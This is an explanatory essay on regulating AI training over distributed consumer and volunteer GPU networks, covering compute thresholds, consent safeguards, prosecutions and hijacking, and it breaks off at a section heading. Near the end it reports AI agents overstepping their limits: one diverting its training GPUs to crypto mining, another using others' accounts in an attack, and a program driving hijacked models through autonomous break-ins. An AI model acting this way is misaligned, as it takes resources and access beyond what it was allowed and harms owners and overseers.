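# Governing the use of distributed consumer and volunteer GPUs for AI training

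## What distributed GPU networks are and what counts as unauthorised use

A distributed GPU network is a collection of graphics processors (GPUs) in many places, usually with many owners, that work on shared jobs over the internet. Since 2000, volunteers have lent idle home computers to Folding@home, a project that simulates the movements of proteins for medical research. People began using such networks to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, much more recently. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, date the rise of start-ups in this field to about the beginning of 2024, and estimate that the most prominent of them had raised around $145 million by the time of writing. Proposals to govern AI through computing power usually assume that training happens in large data centres, which are few and easy to find, but some of these networks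 include gaming computers in people's homes.

### What a GPU does, and why training normally happens in one building

A GPU is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, but the same ability makes it suitable for AI. A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), and software measures the error and calculates a small correction to every weight. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a large body of general text. Post-training covers the later stages that refine the model.

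Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP counts the total work in a training run, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures the speed of hardware. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has a theoretical peak speed of close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and would finish that job in about 33 hours if it never had to wait for data. Real runs take two or three times as long. Analysts often express the speed of a mixed pool of GPUs in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined speed.

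Training large models takes thousands of GPUs, and the difficulty is getting them to work together. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters on 16,384 H100s. Usually, each group of GPUs processes its own share of the text, and then all the groups exchange corrections before any of them starts the next step. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the connections this requires. GPUs inside one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and machines in the same cluster exchange tens of gigabytes per second, with delays of a few millionths of a second. A good home connection carries hundreds of mega*bits* per second, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Over a residential uplink, a single exchange for a model with billions of parameters would take tens of minutes, while the corresponding training step takes less than a second in a data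 centre.

One failed chip can also halt the whole run, because a step cannot finish until every participant has finished. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on hardware that a single operator owned and supervised, whereas contributors to an open network come and go every few minutes. Low-communication training eases the bandwidth problem by letting machines train on their own for a while and exchange compressed updates only occasionally. According to Kryś and colleagues, this often reduces communication by as much as a factor of 500.

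### Four kinds of pool

Pools of GPUs differ in who owns the machines, who chooses the work and who can stop it, so a rule that suits one kind of pool may apply to nobody in another.

Folding@home is the best-known case of volunteer computing, in which people lend their idle computers to a project, usually for science and without pay. A volunteer's computer downloads a piece of a simulation, calculates it and sends back the result. The volunteer owns the machine and can pause the software at any time under Folding@home's *Rules & Policies*. A project server assigns the work, and the rules forbid volunteers from manipulating this process to get different tasks. At its peak the project had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and it was the first computing pool of any kind to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Kryś and colleagues rightly warn against reading that figure as a capacity for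 AI training. The pieces of a protein simulation can run largely independently, while the copies of a model in training must repeatedly synchronise with one another.

A GPU marketplace, by contrast, rents out other people's GPUs and pays the owners a share. *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reports that Salad, a company in Utah, lists more than 60,000 daily active consumer GPUs (cards sold for gaming or home use). The article is about inference, which means running finished models, so the figure counts GPUs for hire, not GPUs used for training. Customers choose the work. Owners decide what to share and when, and Salad's *Workload Preferences* lets them refuse some types of job, such as generating adult images. Salad assures customers that owners cannot see the contents of the software running on their machines, so owners have little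 means of learning more about a job. An owner can withdraw one computer, but only Salad can end a customer's job everywhere. Salad's *Terms of Service*, in the version before an update of 29 September 2026, allow it to refuse any content "for any or no reason" and to close an account without cause. They also allow it to monitor use but do not require it to.

Open training networks invite outsiders to help build one particular model. Pluralis, a research company, chose the model and data for one such project, which ran for 40 days in 2026 with 330 contributor nodes. A node is one machine, or one small group of machines in one place, that takes part in a network. Most of the nodes were consumer GPUs. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the machines in its runs as a mix of home computers, cloud instances, and machines from small operators on GPU marketplaces, so a marketplace can also supply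 machines to an open training network.

Pluralis calls its run "permissionless", which normally means that any machine can join a network without a central operator's approval, but the term fits the run only loosely. Any host could apply, but a program called the Authorizer checked each applicant's hardware, connection and software before admitting it and issuing a credential that soon expired. Pluralis could expel a node by not renewing its credential. Contributors held only the middle layers of the model. The first and last layers ran on Pluralis' own cloud machines, and only Pluralis machines averaged the contributors' results. Avraham and colleagues state that the run "was not decentralized". Pluralis could have stopped it at any time. This degree of control may not last, because a test in September 2026 with a larger model removed one central component, the programs through which all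 intermediate results had passed.

Covenant AI made participation more open. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that the company pretrained over Bittensor, a blockchain network whose participants contribute computing power to AI projects. Peers could join and leave freely. Each round, a program called a validator tested how much the submitted updates improved the model on small samples of data, then chose which ones to use. The project expected each peer to provide at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs, so the participants were not hobbyists in the ordinary sense.

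It is less clear who could have stopped the Covenant run. All updates passed through storage that the participants held with Cloudflare, a commercial company, so at least one outside party has some practical control over a run of this design. The powers of Bittensor's founders are in dispute. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026 and alleged that a co-founder, Jacob Steeves, retains authority over it, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports. The company also accused him of suspending "emissions", the tokens that the network pays out. Steeves said he has no power to do that, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

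The last kind of pool links several data centres run by one company, with no volunteers. OpenAI used this approach to train GPT-4.5, and Google used it for Gemini 1.5. Companies do this mainly because the largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, and it is easier to find that much power at several sites than at one. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published the distances between its sites. In each case, one company controls the hardware, chooses the work and can shut it down, so a regulator knows whom to contact.

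### Distributed, decentralised and multi-site training

Policy debates often conflate linked data centres with volunteer networks because both rely on the same low-communication methods. Kryś and colleagues propose using "distributed training" for training across physically distant pools of compute with a central entity in charge, and "decentralised training" for training across pools that a community provides, without a central coordinator. The distinction is useful because a rule addressed to a company can cover the first arrangement, but there may be no one for it to apply to in the second.

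Their wording causes two difficulties. Engineers have long called any training on more than one GPU "distributed", and almost nothing that exists meets the strict definition of "decentralised". Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol is yet fully decentralised. Their own example is INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with contributors on several continents, but Lidin and colleagues point out that only approved participants could join that run. The Agora run would not meet the strict definition either.

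Here, "multi-site training" means one company training one model across several of its own data centres. "Decentralised training" is used more loosely than in Kryś and colleagues, to mean training one model on machines that many owners contribute over the internet, with or without a coordinator. Whether a coordinator exists, and what it can do, therefore has to be checked in each case.

### Three meanings of "unauthorised"

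Unauthorised use of a GPU can mean use without the owner's consent, use that breaks the rules of a network or manufacturer, or use that breaks a law or treaty.

Use is unauthorised when the computer's owner has not consented to it, as when a student installs volunteer software on a laboratory's computers overnight or a programmer hides it inside a free game. Folding@home forbids both. Its software may run only on machines that the user owns or has the owner's explicit permission to use, and nobody may bundle it into another program without the user's knowledge. Administrators can restrict what users install, security software can remove hidden programs, and in serious cases prosecutors can use the computer misuse laws that most countries already have. The owner's complaint is the same whether the program trains a model, mines cryptocurrency or folds proteins, so a new law about AI would add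 little.

The rules of a network or manufacturer raise a separate problem, because the computer's owner may be the one who breaks them. Suppose a contributor to a training run alters the software on his own computer so that it returns false results and spoils the shared model. He has consented to the use of his computer, and in many places he may have committed no crime, but he has broken the terms on which the others let him in. The network can enforce those terms itself. The Authorizer in the Agora run checked that each node was running an unmodified copy of the software, and could bar a single node or a person's account. Internet providers and universities also set conditions, and Salad warns its customers that a provider may prohibit or restrict the use of its platform. Chip makers can set rules in their licences. In 2017 Nvidia added a clause to the driver licence for its GeForce gaming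 cards that barred most use in data centres, though such a clause does not apply to home computers. The remedies for breaking any of these rules are contractual, such as closing an account, refusing a credential or possibly bringing a civil claim.

Most of the policy debate concerns unauthorised use in the sense of breaking a law or treaty. For example, a developer might have to notify a regulator of any training run above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation or hardware at which legal duties begin. To escape notice, the developer could split the run among several cloud providers, so that each sees only a modest job. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Every owner has agreed and the developer pays every bill, so neither the owners nor the providers have a grievance to pursue, and they might not know about the breach. Detecting it would require providers to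 share information about their customers, and someone with legal authority would have to act on that information.

The same difficulty is greater in a volunteer network. If a treaty prohibited a training run and ten thousand people knowingly joined it with their own computers, better passwords and stricter terms of service would not prevent it, because everyone with control over the machines would support the run.

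No such treaty exists, and contributing one's own GPU to a training run is generally lawful today. General law still applies, such as sanctions that forbid dealings with certain people or states, but lending a graphics card to train a model ordinarily needs no licence. Where special rules exist, they mostly bind people other than the GPU's owner or cover only some hardware. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the resulting duties fall on the model's provider, not on people who own GPUs. American export controls were extended to a gaming card in 2023, when they restricted sales of the GeForce RTX 4090 to China, but they mainly govern where a chip may go, and much less what its lawful owner may compute with it. Where a national law exists, a marketplace can help apply it to individual machines,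 as Salad does when it blocks adult workloads in countries that prohibit possession of such material. For now, people who call volunteer training "unauthorised" in the legal sense are usually describing a proposed rule, or one that holds only for certain chips and countries.

There are six competing views on what the rules should be. The first is to regulate only the largest developers and clusters and leave small pools alone. The second is to make networks and device owners responsible for what their machines do. The third is to rely on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a provider to verify who is renting its computing power. The fourth is to rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware that report or limit how the chip is used. The fifth, more demanding, is to set an international limit on training, with registered clusters and possibly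 a chip registry, an official record of who holds which AI chips and where. The sixth is to reject all such extensions of the rules and keep personal computing free. People disagree about how powerful the models from these networks can become, whether anyone can detect and stop the training, and how much the controls would burden gamers, researchers and volunteers.

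## The case for regulating only the largest developers and clusters

The simplest proposal is to regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models and make no separate rules for small GPU networks. Its supporters argue that only a few companies can train such models, and that their data centres are too large to hide. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can oversee AI through computing power, call fears about dispersed training overstated. They write that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time), even when they combine several sites. A government would therefore have few companies to watch.

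Heim and Pilz discuss companies that spread a training run over several data centres, so their argument does not directly address volunteers. The article relies there on Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, who considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

Kryś and colleagues think government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and people can develop good enough defences. Both conditions matter, because a model two years behind the frontier is less dangerous if software companies have spent those two years fixing the weaknesses it could exploit. Kryś and colleagues do not specify how long the lag must be or which defences would be enough, so their conditions do not settle whether governments should intervene. They take no position on whether decentralised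 AI is a good thing, and recommend judging it by its "marginal risk", meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools.

### Why large clusters are an easy target

California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. At realistic speeds, a run of that size would occupy roughly 30,000 H100s for three months. A developer has to buy or rent those chips from a small number of suppliers, find tens of megawatts of electricity and house the machines somewhere. Splitting them among smaller sites would not hide them, according to Transformer, because the sites would need large new fibre-optic connections and people would notice the construction. The fibre argument is weaker for training methods that need little communication between sites, but the developer still has to obtain the chips.

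*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains why legislators measure computation even though their real concern is danger. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts and a regulator can verify it afterwards, whereas a model's abilities sometimes surprise even its developer. A run above a high threshold also costs millions of dollars, so the rule does not affect small companies, universities or individual researchers. The article recommends using a threshold only to select models for closer examination, because computation is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be.

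### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. It also required owners to report large clusters, which it defined as machines in a single data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s). A network of home computers could not have met this definition at any size, because its machines are in different buildings and have much slower connections. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal threshold of this kind has replaced it.

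One of the European Union's two thresholds helps identify general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, though this is not a fixed rule. The Commission raised the figure after a consultation because academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the smaller models only for research, and it did not think the AI Act should cover such models. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

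A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act's threshold for systemic risk, must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's *General FAQ* states that it enforces them from 2 August 2026, with fines if necessary. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

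The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets the state's threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the act applies from 1 January 2026. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models.

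The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures for computation and revenue, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

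The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token can be used to estimate which thresholds a volunteer network might reach. A 72-billion-parameter model, the size of Covenant AI's, would pass 10²³ FLOP after about 230 billion tokens. It would need about 23 trillion tokens to pass 10²⁵ and 230 trillion to pass 10²⁶. Meta used around 15 trillion for the largest version of Llama 3. So for now, the EU's lower threshold is the most likely to affect an open training network.

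### Who is responsible for a jointly trained model

If several hundred strangers train a model on their own GPUs and publish it, the EU's duties fall on the "provider". The AI Act defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. Under the European Commission's guidelines, when different people or organisations develop a model for a "collaborative or consortium", the coordinator is usually the provider, though the collaborative itself might be. The Commission decides case by case, and its guidelines do not bind the courts.

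This probably covers the open networks that exist. Pluralis, which controlled its run, would be the natural provider if it placed the result on the EU market. So would Covenant AI for its own model, even though it did not choose who took part. A person who only lent a graphics card would not normally be a provider, and neither would a website that hosts the finished file. A project with no coordinator is harder to deal with, because calling the collaborative the provider does not establish whom the Commission should contact. The Commission might instead pursue whoever first published the model under their own name, although none of its examples covers that case.

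A network might also argue that it has not placed anything on the market. The AI Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving a model away. Hobbyists who publish a model for its own sake would have a better argument than a company that pays its contributors in tokens and hopes to profit from the result. If the Act does apply, a model with open weights, a free licence and no monetisation is still exempt from most of the documentation duties, though not from the copyright policy or the summary of training data. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption, nor would a network that kept its model on its own servers and charged for access.

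For notification of large models, the Commission expects providers to estimate their training computation in advance, because it assumes they allocate computing resources before training begins. The coordinator of an open network cannot know which machines will join, but can still calculate the total from the number of parameters and the planned number of tokens. The notification duty is therefore workable where somebody plans the run.

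Many networks may never train a model from scratch. Kryś and colleagues expect post-training to suit distributed networks particularly well, because some of its methods need little communication. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a network could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming a provider. Post-training can add substantial abilities with much less computation than that. This weakens the case for regulating by size, because a small network could start from a powerful open model and still have no duties of its own.

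California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started training, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that organised such a run would probably qualify. If nobody organised it, each contributor could argue that they had supplied only a tiny part of the total. SB 53 does not define "person". New York's definition includes any "group of persons acting in concert", so its attorney general could argue that volunteers who knowingly trained a model together were jointly its developer. That argument would be much weaker against someone who rented out a gaming PC through a marketplace without knowing what the job was.

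Neither state exempts developers simply for being non-profits. The $500 million test counts gross revenue, so a non-profit with enough revenue would be a large developer. A developer must include the revenue of its affiliates, meaning entities that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Contributors to a volunteer network are not affiliates, so the network would almost certainly fall below the threshold. A small non-profit above 10²⁶ FLOP would still have to publish its report and notify the state of incidents. However, it would not be fined under either act for failing to do so, because the civil penalties apply only to large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that New York, unlike California, also excludes accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic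 research on AI models.

### Whether dispersed training defeats thresholds

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, doubts that compute thresholds can last. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argues that as computing gets cheaper, more and more small developers cross any fixed threshold. A legal briefing on JD Supra cites a projection that around 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by the beginning of 2030. Ball argues that if legislators raise the threshold to exempt small developers, they will miss capable models, because developers also learn to achieve more with less computation. He notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release.

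Ball thinks training across many sites adds to the problem, because a developer could split 10²⁶ FLOP among several facilities and hide the total from the government. He thinks AI training is unlikely ever to resemble Folding@home, and he is not very worried that OpenAI would hide its training this way. He is more concerned about other developers, and about rules that drive AI development out of sight, as he believes prohibition did with drugs. He accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get the largest companies to talk to the government about their plans.

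A developer's duties under the European and state laws depend on how many operations went into the model, so dividing a run among several data centres does not change them. But under Executive Order 14110, a company could have avoided the cluster rule by keeping each site below the limit, though it would still have had to report the model. Ball's objection is strongest against identity checks that apply only to large rentals, because developers could evade those checks through compute structuring.

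The main reply, from Kryś and colleagues, is that low-communication training methods change how developers can use their chips, but not how many chips an advanced model takes. Large companies can also adopt any method that works well for a volunteer network and run it on far more hardware. This is a good answer to the claim that dispersed training will soon let small groups overtake the leaders. It may become less reassuring as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model improves by trial and error, because it requires machines to exchange updates less often. Erdil told Transformer that researchers do not yet understand well how this will develop.

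The reply does not address Ball's point about efficiency. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years and 10²⁴ in five. Legislators have allowed for some change. The European Commission can adjust its threshold and designate individual models, and from 2027 a California state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The California Legislature also acknowledges in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

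California's department must aim to keep the definition focused on frontier models, which would probably mean raising the threshold over time. Small networks would then remain exempt, even after their models could do what had worried legislators about earlier frontier models. Whether this is safe depends on the second half of Kryś and colleagues' test. Defenders can use the time before small networks catch up to repair software that an AI model might attack, but it may be much harder to prepare for a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon. If defences against such a model remain poor, a network that trains one several years after the leading companies is still dangerous, and a rule that covers only the largest developers would not apply to it.

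## The case for making networks and device owners responsible

A network too small to reach any threshold can still use people's computers for work they did not agree to. Some proposals address this wrong through consent rules, network security and existing computer-crime law, regardless of how capable the resulting model is.

One practical advantage is that a court does not have to predict what an AI model might do, because there is a victim with a measurable loss in electricity, wear and exposure to attack. The duties also fall on people who can carry them out. Network operators decide which programs to send to members' machines, and whoever administers a computer decides what to install and which services to open to the internet.

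### How BOINC controls what runs

Most of the relevant safeguards are older than chatbots. BOINC, the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing, is free software that scientists use to run volunteer computing projects. According to *V-BOINC* (2013), about 900,000 people were then taking part.

Volunteers choose which BOINC projects to join and are largely responsible for vetting them. BOINC's developers publish a list of projects they know, but they do not run the projects, each of which has its own servers. Anyone can start a project, and volunteers can join one that isn't listed by entering its web address. A security blog from IBM advises people to learn about a project before joining, because a program's digital signature shows only who signed it.

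The project then sends a signed program to the volunteer's computer, where the BOINC client software checks the signature before running the program. This guards against an attack described in BOINC's *Security issues in volunteer computing*, in which intruders break into a project's server and try to pass off a virus as a scientific program. The protection fails if the intruders also get the signing key. *A BOINC based, citizen-science project for pixel Spectral Energy Distribution fitting* (2013) describes a galaxy-research project that generated its signing certificate on its main server and let only two people set up login access. BOINC's *Server security* (2026) warns that a project that uses these mechanisms incorrectly could, in the worst case, spread malicious software to large numbers of computers.

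Isolation limits what a program can do once it is running. BOINC can run programs as native code, directly on the volunteer's operating system, and the galaxy project's developers acknowledged that such code "could easily compromise the client system". On macOS and some versions of Linux, BOINC can run projects with reduced permissions. *V-BOINC* proposed stronger isolation, in which the project would send a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one, and the scientific program would run there, away from the owner's files.

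Finally, the project checks the results. *BOINC* (2019), a technical description of the platform, explains that the server can give the same job to two unrelated computers and compare their answers. Different processors may give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so the server can pair machines with similar hardware and software. Running every job twice would at least halve the network's useful capacity, so the server counts how many consecutive results from each computer have passed and checks reliable computers less often. These checks protect the project from errors and from volunteers who fake results to earn credit, but they do not help the owner find out what the work is for.

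### Where a project could switch to AI training

An operator could switch a project from science to AI training by signing and publishing a new program. Volunteers' computers would download it automatically, and the signature would be genuine. A sandbox would confine the training program as well as it confined the simulation, and pairs of similar computers could still check each other's results. Every safeguard would work as intended, but many volunteers would not notice the change because the operator chooses the program name that the client displays.

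BOINC hands out jobs that computers can do independently, so the most likely switch would be to work such as training many small models, or generating and scoring practice answers for a larger one, rather than pretraining a large language model. Some volunteers would be happy to help with this, so the objection is to changing the work without asking them. MLC@Home, a BOINC project that began in 2020, openly trained small neural networks for research.

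Asking volunteers for consent again when the work changes could prevent that. When a volunteer joins, the client could record a short description of the work, including its purpose, who will own the results and how heavily it will use the GPU. If the operator later published a program outside that description, the client would not run it until the volunteer accepted a new description, and it would treat no response as a refusal. An announcement on the project's website would be a much weaker safeguard, since people who installed the client years ago may never visit the site again.

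The client could not reliably check whether the description was true, so an operator could still label a training job as protein research. But if the operator had to sign the description along with the program, investigators would have evidence of the deception, which would make dishonest operators easier to prosecute. Fresh consent would also stop operators who are honest but careless.

The notice would not stop someone who installs the client on a stranger's computer, because that person would also accept it. Vumetric's *SocGholish Malware Exploits BOINC Project for Covert Cyberattacks* (2024) reports such a case. Attackers installed BOINC on victims' machines under names such as "SecurityHealthService.exe" and set it to start automatically. A BOINC client takes work from whichever project it has joined, so whoever installs it can choose what the computer does. The remedies in such cases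 are security software, which can detect the disguised program, and prosecution of the attackers.

### What marketplaces and Microsoft's filing offer owners

GPU marketplaces generally promise owners more isolation than BOINC's ordinary programs have, but give them less information about the work. Salad runs customers' software in containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer. Golem, a marketplace that takes payment in cryptocurrency, uses virtual machines and publishes the source code of its node software. Golem lets owners set a price and limit the memory and disk space a customer may use, and Salad lets them refuse some categories of work.

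These safeguards have limits. Containers share parts of the owner's operating system, and in 2024 the security company Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's container software that could give a malicious container access to the host computer's files. Publishing the node software lets outsiders check how it isolates jobs and what it monitors, but does not reveal what a particular customer is computing. Owners may be contributing to services such as Civitai, an image-sharing site that uses more than 600 home graphics cards on Salad to make 10 million images a day, according to SMARTmania's *Vaše PC může v noci brigádničit pro AI*. The article puts the number of GPUs working on Salad each day at about 16,000, far below the 60,000 "daily active" cards in the Tom's Hardware report, so at least one figure is out of date or they count different things.

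Microsoft filed a patent application for an opt-in network for training AI models on 30 April 2025, and the US patent office published it on 5 November 2026. News outlets disagree about whether the patent has been granted. TechRadar's *'That'll definitely bring in the year of the Linux desktop'* calls it a granted patent, and SMARTmania dates the grant to 10 November, while Infobae's *Una patente de Microsoft contempla pagar a los usuarios* (2026) describes an application that has not been approved. Centrum.cz's *Zaplatili jste za grafiku tisíce?* gives the number as US 2026/0349820 A1. "A1" denotes a published application, so the 5 November document was not itself a granted patent. Microsoft has not announced a product based on it.

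The filing describes dividing training into small tasks for gaming PCs, laptops and phones. Software would monitor each device's GPU load, memory, temperature and power use. It would assign work when the device was idle, and reduce or stop it when the device got hot or the owner opened a demanding program. Tasks could use at most 80 per cent of the memory. The system would compare results from several devices given the same task, and stop sending work to a device whose reliability score fell too low. Owners would have to register and expressly authorise the use of their hardware. They could earn money, access to the trained model or credits for software. However, Centrum.cz points out that payment appears only in the description, not in the 20 claims, which define what the patent would protect.

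Registration would show that an owner had agreed to lend a GPU, but not which models the owner was willing to train. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* reports that Microsoft could act as a middleman for other organisations, and questions whether owners would have enough control over the jobs on their machines. A single authorisation would cover every customer unless Microsoft asked again when the customer or purpose changed. BOINC has the same gap, but it matters more under Microsoft's proposal because owners would have less reason to know who the customers were.

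### Prosecutions and settlements

The best-known prosecution over volunteer computing shows that criminal law can reach the person who installs the software, but also that it can be badly suited to such cases. In early 1999 David McOwen, a computer technician at DeKalb Technical College in Georgia, installed software from distributed.net on college computers. Distributed.net was a non-profit network whose members were trying to break an encryption code as a public challenge. The college suspended McOwen in January 2000, and he resigned. In 2001 the state charged him with one count of computer theft and seven of computer trespass, together punishable by up to 120 years in prison, according to Harrison (2001).

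The outcome was far milder. The Georgia Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case* (2002) states that McOwen pleaded guilty to eight felony counts and received a year's probation on each, with $2,100 in restitution and 80 hours of community service. Bonisteel's *Criminal Charges Settled In Distributed-Computing Case* (2002) reports the same penalties but adds that McOwen would have no criminal record, because Georgia's First Offender Act applied. That act allows a defendant who pleads guilty to avoid a conviction by completing the sentence.

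McOwen pleaded guilty, so no trial settled whether he had fair notice that the college prohibited the software. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought the state would have struggled to prove that McOwen knew he lacked authorisation. Bonisteel notes that the San Diego Supercomputer Center was publicising its own part in the same challenge at about the time the college suspended McOwen. But *Thoughts on Dnet* (Knell, 2001), an opinion piece sympathetic to McOwen, maintains that distributed.net had repeatedly warned its members against such installations.

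The state's damage estimate was also hard to defend. The state counted 59 cents of bandwidth for every second the software was installed, which came to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A university that wants to keep training software off its computers would do better to publish a clear rule and block unapproved programs than to rely on a case like this one. Federal law may not help much either, because the US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone entitled to use a computer does not break the main federal hacking law merely by using that access for an improper purpose.

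The ESEA case is closer to a project that changes its purpose. ESEA ran servers for competitive video games and required players to install anti-cheat software with full administrative access to their computers. According to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint*, an employee used that software from 12 to 30 April 2013 to mine Bitcoin on players' GPUs. The mining code tracked mouse movements so that it ran only when the player was away. Microsoft's filing also describes running work while a device is idle, which is a courtesy to the owner in an opt-in scheme but helped to hide the mining in ESEA's case.

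New Jersey accused ESEA of deceptive business practices and unauthorised access. GameSpot's *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey* reports that the mining earned $3,602.21 and that, according to the state, it affected over 14,000 computers. ESEA agreed to a $1 million settlement, with $675,000 suspended as long as it complied with the terms. The remaining $325,000 was about 90 times the mining earnings. ESEA admitted nothing, and its head, Eric Thunberg, told PCGamesN that he disagreed with the state's account. The settlement has limited legal weight because, under its terms, it should not serve as precedent, apart from a few narrow exceptions.

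Its terms are still a good model for a consent rule. ESEA may not put any code on a person's computer without "explicit authorization" and clear and conspicuous notice beforehand. A separate judgment against Sean Hunczak, the employee who ran the mining code, requires the notice to come immediately before the code is deployed and to explain its nature and extent. In volunteer computing, this stricter rule would prohibit switching people's machines to AI training without telling them, because agreeing to a protein simulation two years earlier would not count as notice of the new work.

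In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission and New Jersey settled with the developer of Prized, a phone app that they said secretly mined virtual currency. But in 2022 Japan's Supreme Court acquitted a man who had put a mining script on his website without telling visitors, partly because the script had little effect on their computers. The operator of a network that took a little computing power from each of many machines might make a similar argument, so a rule specifically requiring consent would be more reliable than general computer-crime law.

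### Whether anyone has taken GPUs for AI work

There appears to be no public record from 2025 or 2026 of a person or an AI agent taking over other people's GPUs to train a model. Such a takeover could have gone unnoticed, because the owner might see only a slow computer and a higher electricity bill. But hijacked home computers are poorly suited to training large models because of the bandwidth and reliability problems already described, and a hijacker can make money from them more simply by mining cryptocurrency.

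Thieves do take computing power to run finished models, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and captured the instructions of an attack program. The program was designed to use strangers' models to plan and carry out break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) explains that the owner of a hijacked model pays the processing costs or usage fees. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, but many were only scans, and the figure does not show how many real owners lost computing power. SecurityWeek reports that one criminal operation made money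 from more than 30 hijacked models.

Home computers are among the possible targets. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 publicly accessible computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own hardware. Some were on residential networks. An owner can usually prevent this kind of theft by setting the program to accept connections only from the computer it runs on, or by requiring a password.

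AI agents have misused computing power too, though for other purposes. *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an experimental agent called ROME diverted GPUs from its own training to cryptocurrency mining. In *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face*, Thubron reports that an OpenAI agent used other people's accounts on four online services during the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

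These cases support better network security, but they do not justify making every careless owner liable for what an intruder does. A company or university with technical staff can reasonably be required to secure its machines. A household that misconfigures a program is mainly a victim, and it might not report the intrusion if it could be penalized. Software makers could help by shipping programs with outside access switched off, and internet providers could warn customers whose computers are exposed.

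### Willing contributors and networks without an operator

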